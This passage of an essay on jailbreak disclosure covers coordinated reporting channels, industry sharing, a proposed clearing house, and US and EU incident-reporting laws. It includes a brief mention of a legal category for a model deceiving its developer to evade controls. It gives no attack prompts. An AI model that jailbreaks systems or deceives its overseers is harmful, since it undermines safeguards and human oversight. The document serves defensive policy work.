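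Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, turns one form with six required fields into a standard report that the finder can send to several developers, government agencies and incident databases. At its launch in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One planned recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with all affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identifier, which would make later reports of the same flaw easier to recognise.

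Developers also share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that limits the use of shared information to safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but gives no numbers. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison of four models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

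Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearing house to accept reports all year round, grade them by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. After a fixed period, finders could publish and receive credit. But the clearing house would hold many unfixed jailbreaks in one place, so a leak from it could be worse than a leak from any one developer. Gleave and Barton-Cooper don't estimate that risk. The clearing house would reduce overall risk only if the risk of a leak were smaller than the combined risk from the separate disclosures it replaced.

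In the meantime, they ask for changes that each developer could make immediately. Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders should be allowed to tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Developers should also publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, because a finder currently can't check whether a company has underrated a report. Ideally, finders could appeal a grade to an independent expert.

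### Are jailbreak reports worth collecting?

Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the buttons and found that users can flag an answer but can't describe the method that produced it, and aren't guaranteed a response.

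Google's argument is reasonable for narrow jailbreaks, which are so common that fixing each one achieves little, but it is much weaker for universal ones. Peng and colleagues' best patch, built from a single example of an attack strategy, stopped most variants of that strategy. A developer can't build such a patch if no one is able to send it the example.

A related essay on ICLR Blogposts argues that many academic jailbreak papers reveal no new vulnerability. They improve a known attack by a few percentage points or slightly change one that a developer has patched, and researchers already know that such changes often work. The author wants work that breaks a defence people believed to be robust or examines new kinds of system. Colleagues replied that incremental work trains researchers and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs, and the author largely agrees.

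In Bayesian terms, the essay is right about most of these papers. If a variant of a known attack would work on a weakly protected model almost regardless of what else is true, its success has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The paper can still give attackers a working prompt, so the case for publishing its details is weak. Private reports of a known flaw are still useful. If five people send in the same old jailbreak, their reports show that rediscovery is common and that the fix is urgent.

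### When the law requires a report

Reporting laws could give governments information that finders and companies keep to themselves, but the main ones generally apply only after harm occurs. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of its four kinds of incident require harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

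A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates without causing harm fits none of these categories. The fourth covers deception by the model, whereas in a jailbreak the user deceives the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, so a harmless jailbreak shouldn't count as one either. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also included critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which could have covered a serious universal jailbreak.

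The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 73) and of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak alone does not qualify, but it could if the user then injures someone with the model's help, because the definition includes indirect results.

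So none of these laws would have required Anthropic to report what Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, if it caused no harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends leaving near-misses out of mandatory reporting. It argues that broad definitions would make serious incidents harder to find among minor ones, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, but the concern is reasonable. It applies much less to a regular count of jailbreaks without their details, which would not require an urgent response or reveal anything an attacker could use.

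### What published counts would add

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long fixes take. To help predict further failures, it should also publish how many people independently reported each jailbreak. Suppose it receives 60 reports in a year, which could fall into families in either of two ways.

| | Many families | Few families |
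|---|---|---|
| Distinct families | 40 | 12 |
| Families with only one report | 30 | 3 |
| Families with more than one report | 25% | 75% |
| Good–Turing estimate that the next report is of a new family | 50% | 5% |

A total of 60 jailbreaks could come from many families or from only a few. If there are many, developers should expect to keep seeing new kinds of jailbreak, each with a fairly low chance of rediscovery. If there are few, developers have probably seen most of what current searchers will find, but they should fix those jailbreaks quickly because others keep finding them.

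Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. If finders tested each jailbreak on several developers' models and reported where it didn't work as well as where it did, the counts would provide a transfer rate for the four-developer calculation.

Bounties usually pay only for new finds, which discourages the duplicate reports that such counts need. A small payment for independent duplicates would help, as long as the programme checks that one person isn't reporting under several names. Herr and colleagues say some bounty hunters do this. Copies of a published jailbreak should again go in a separate count.

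Per-model totals also need a measure of search effort, or a developer that ignores its inbox will appear to have the safest model.

Publishing early doesn't have to reveal anything dangerous. For the software flaws that Claude finds, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each report, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Someone who finds a jailbreak could use the same method to prove when they found it. But two people who describe the same jailbreak in different words will produce unrelated hashes, so someone still has to read both reports to recognise a rediscovery.
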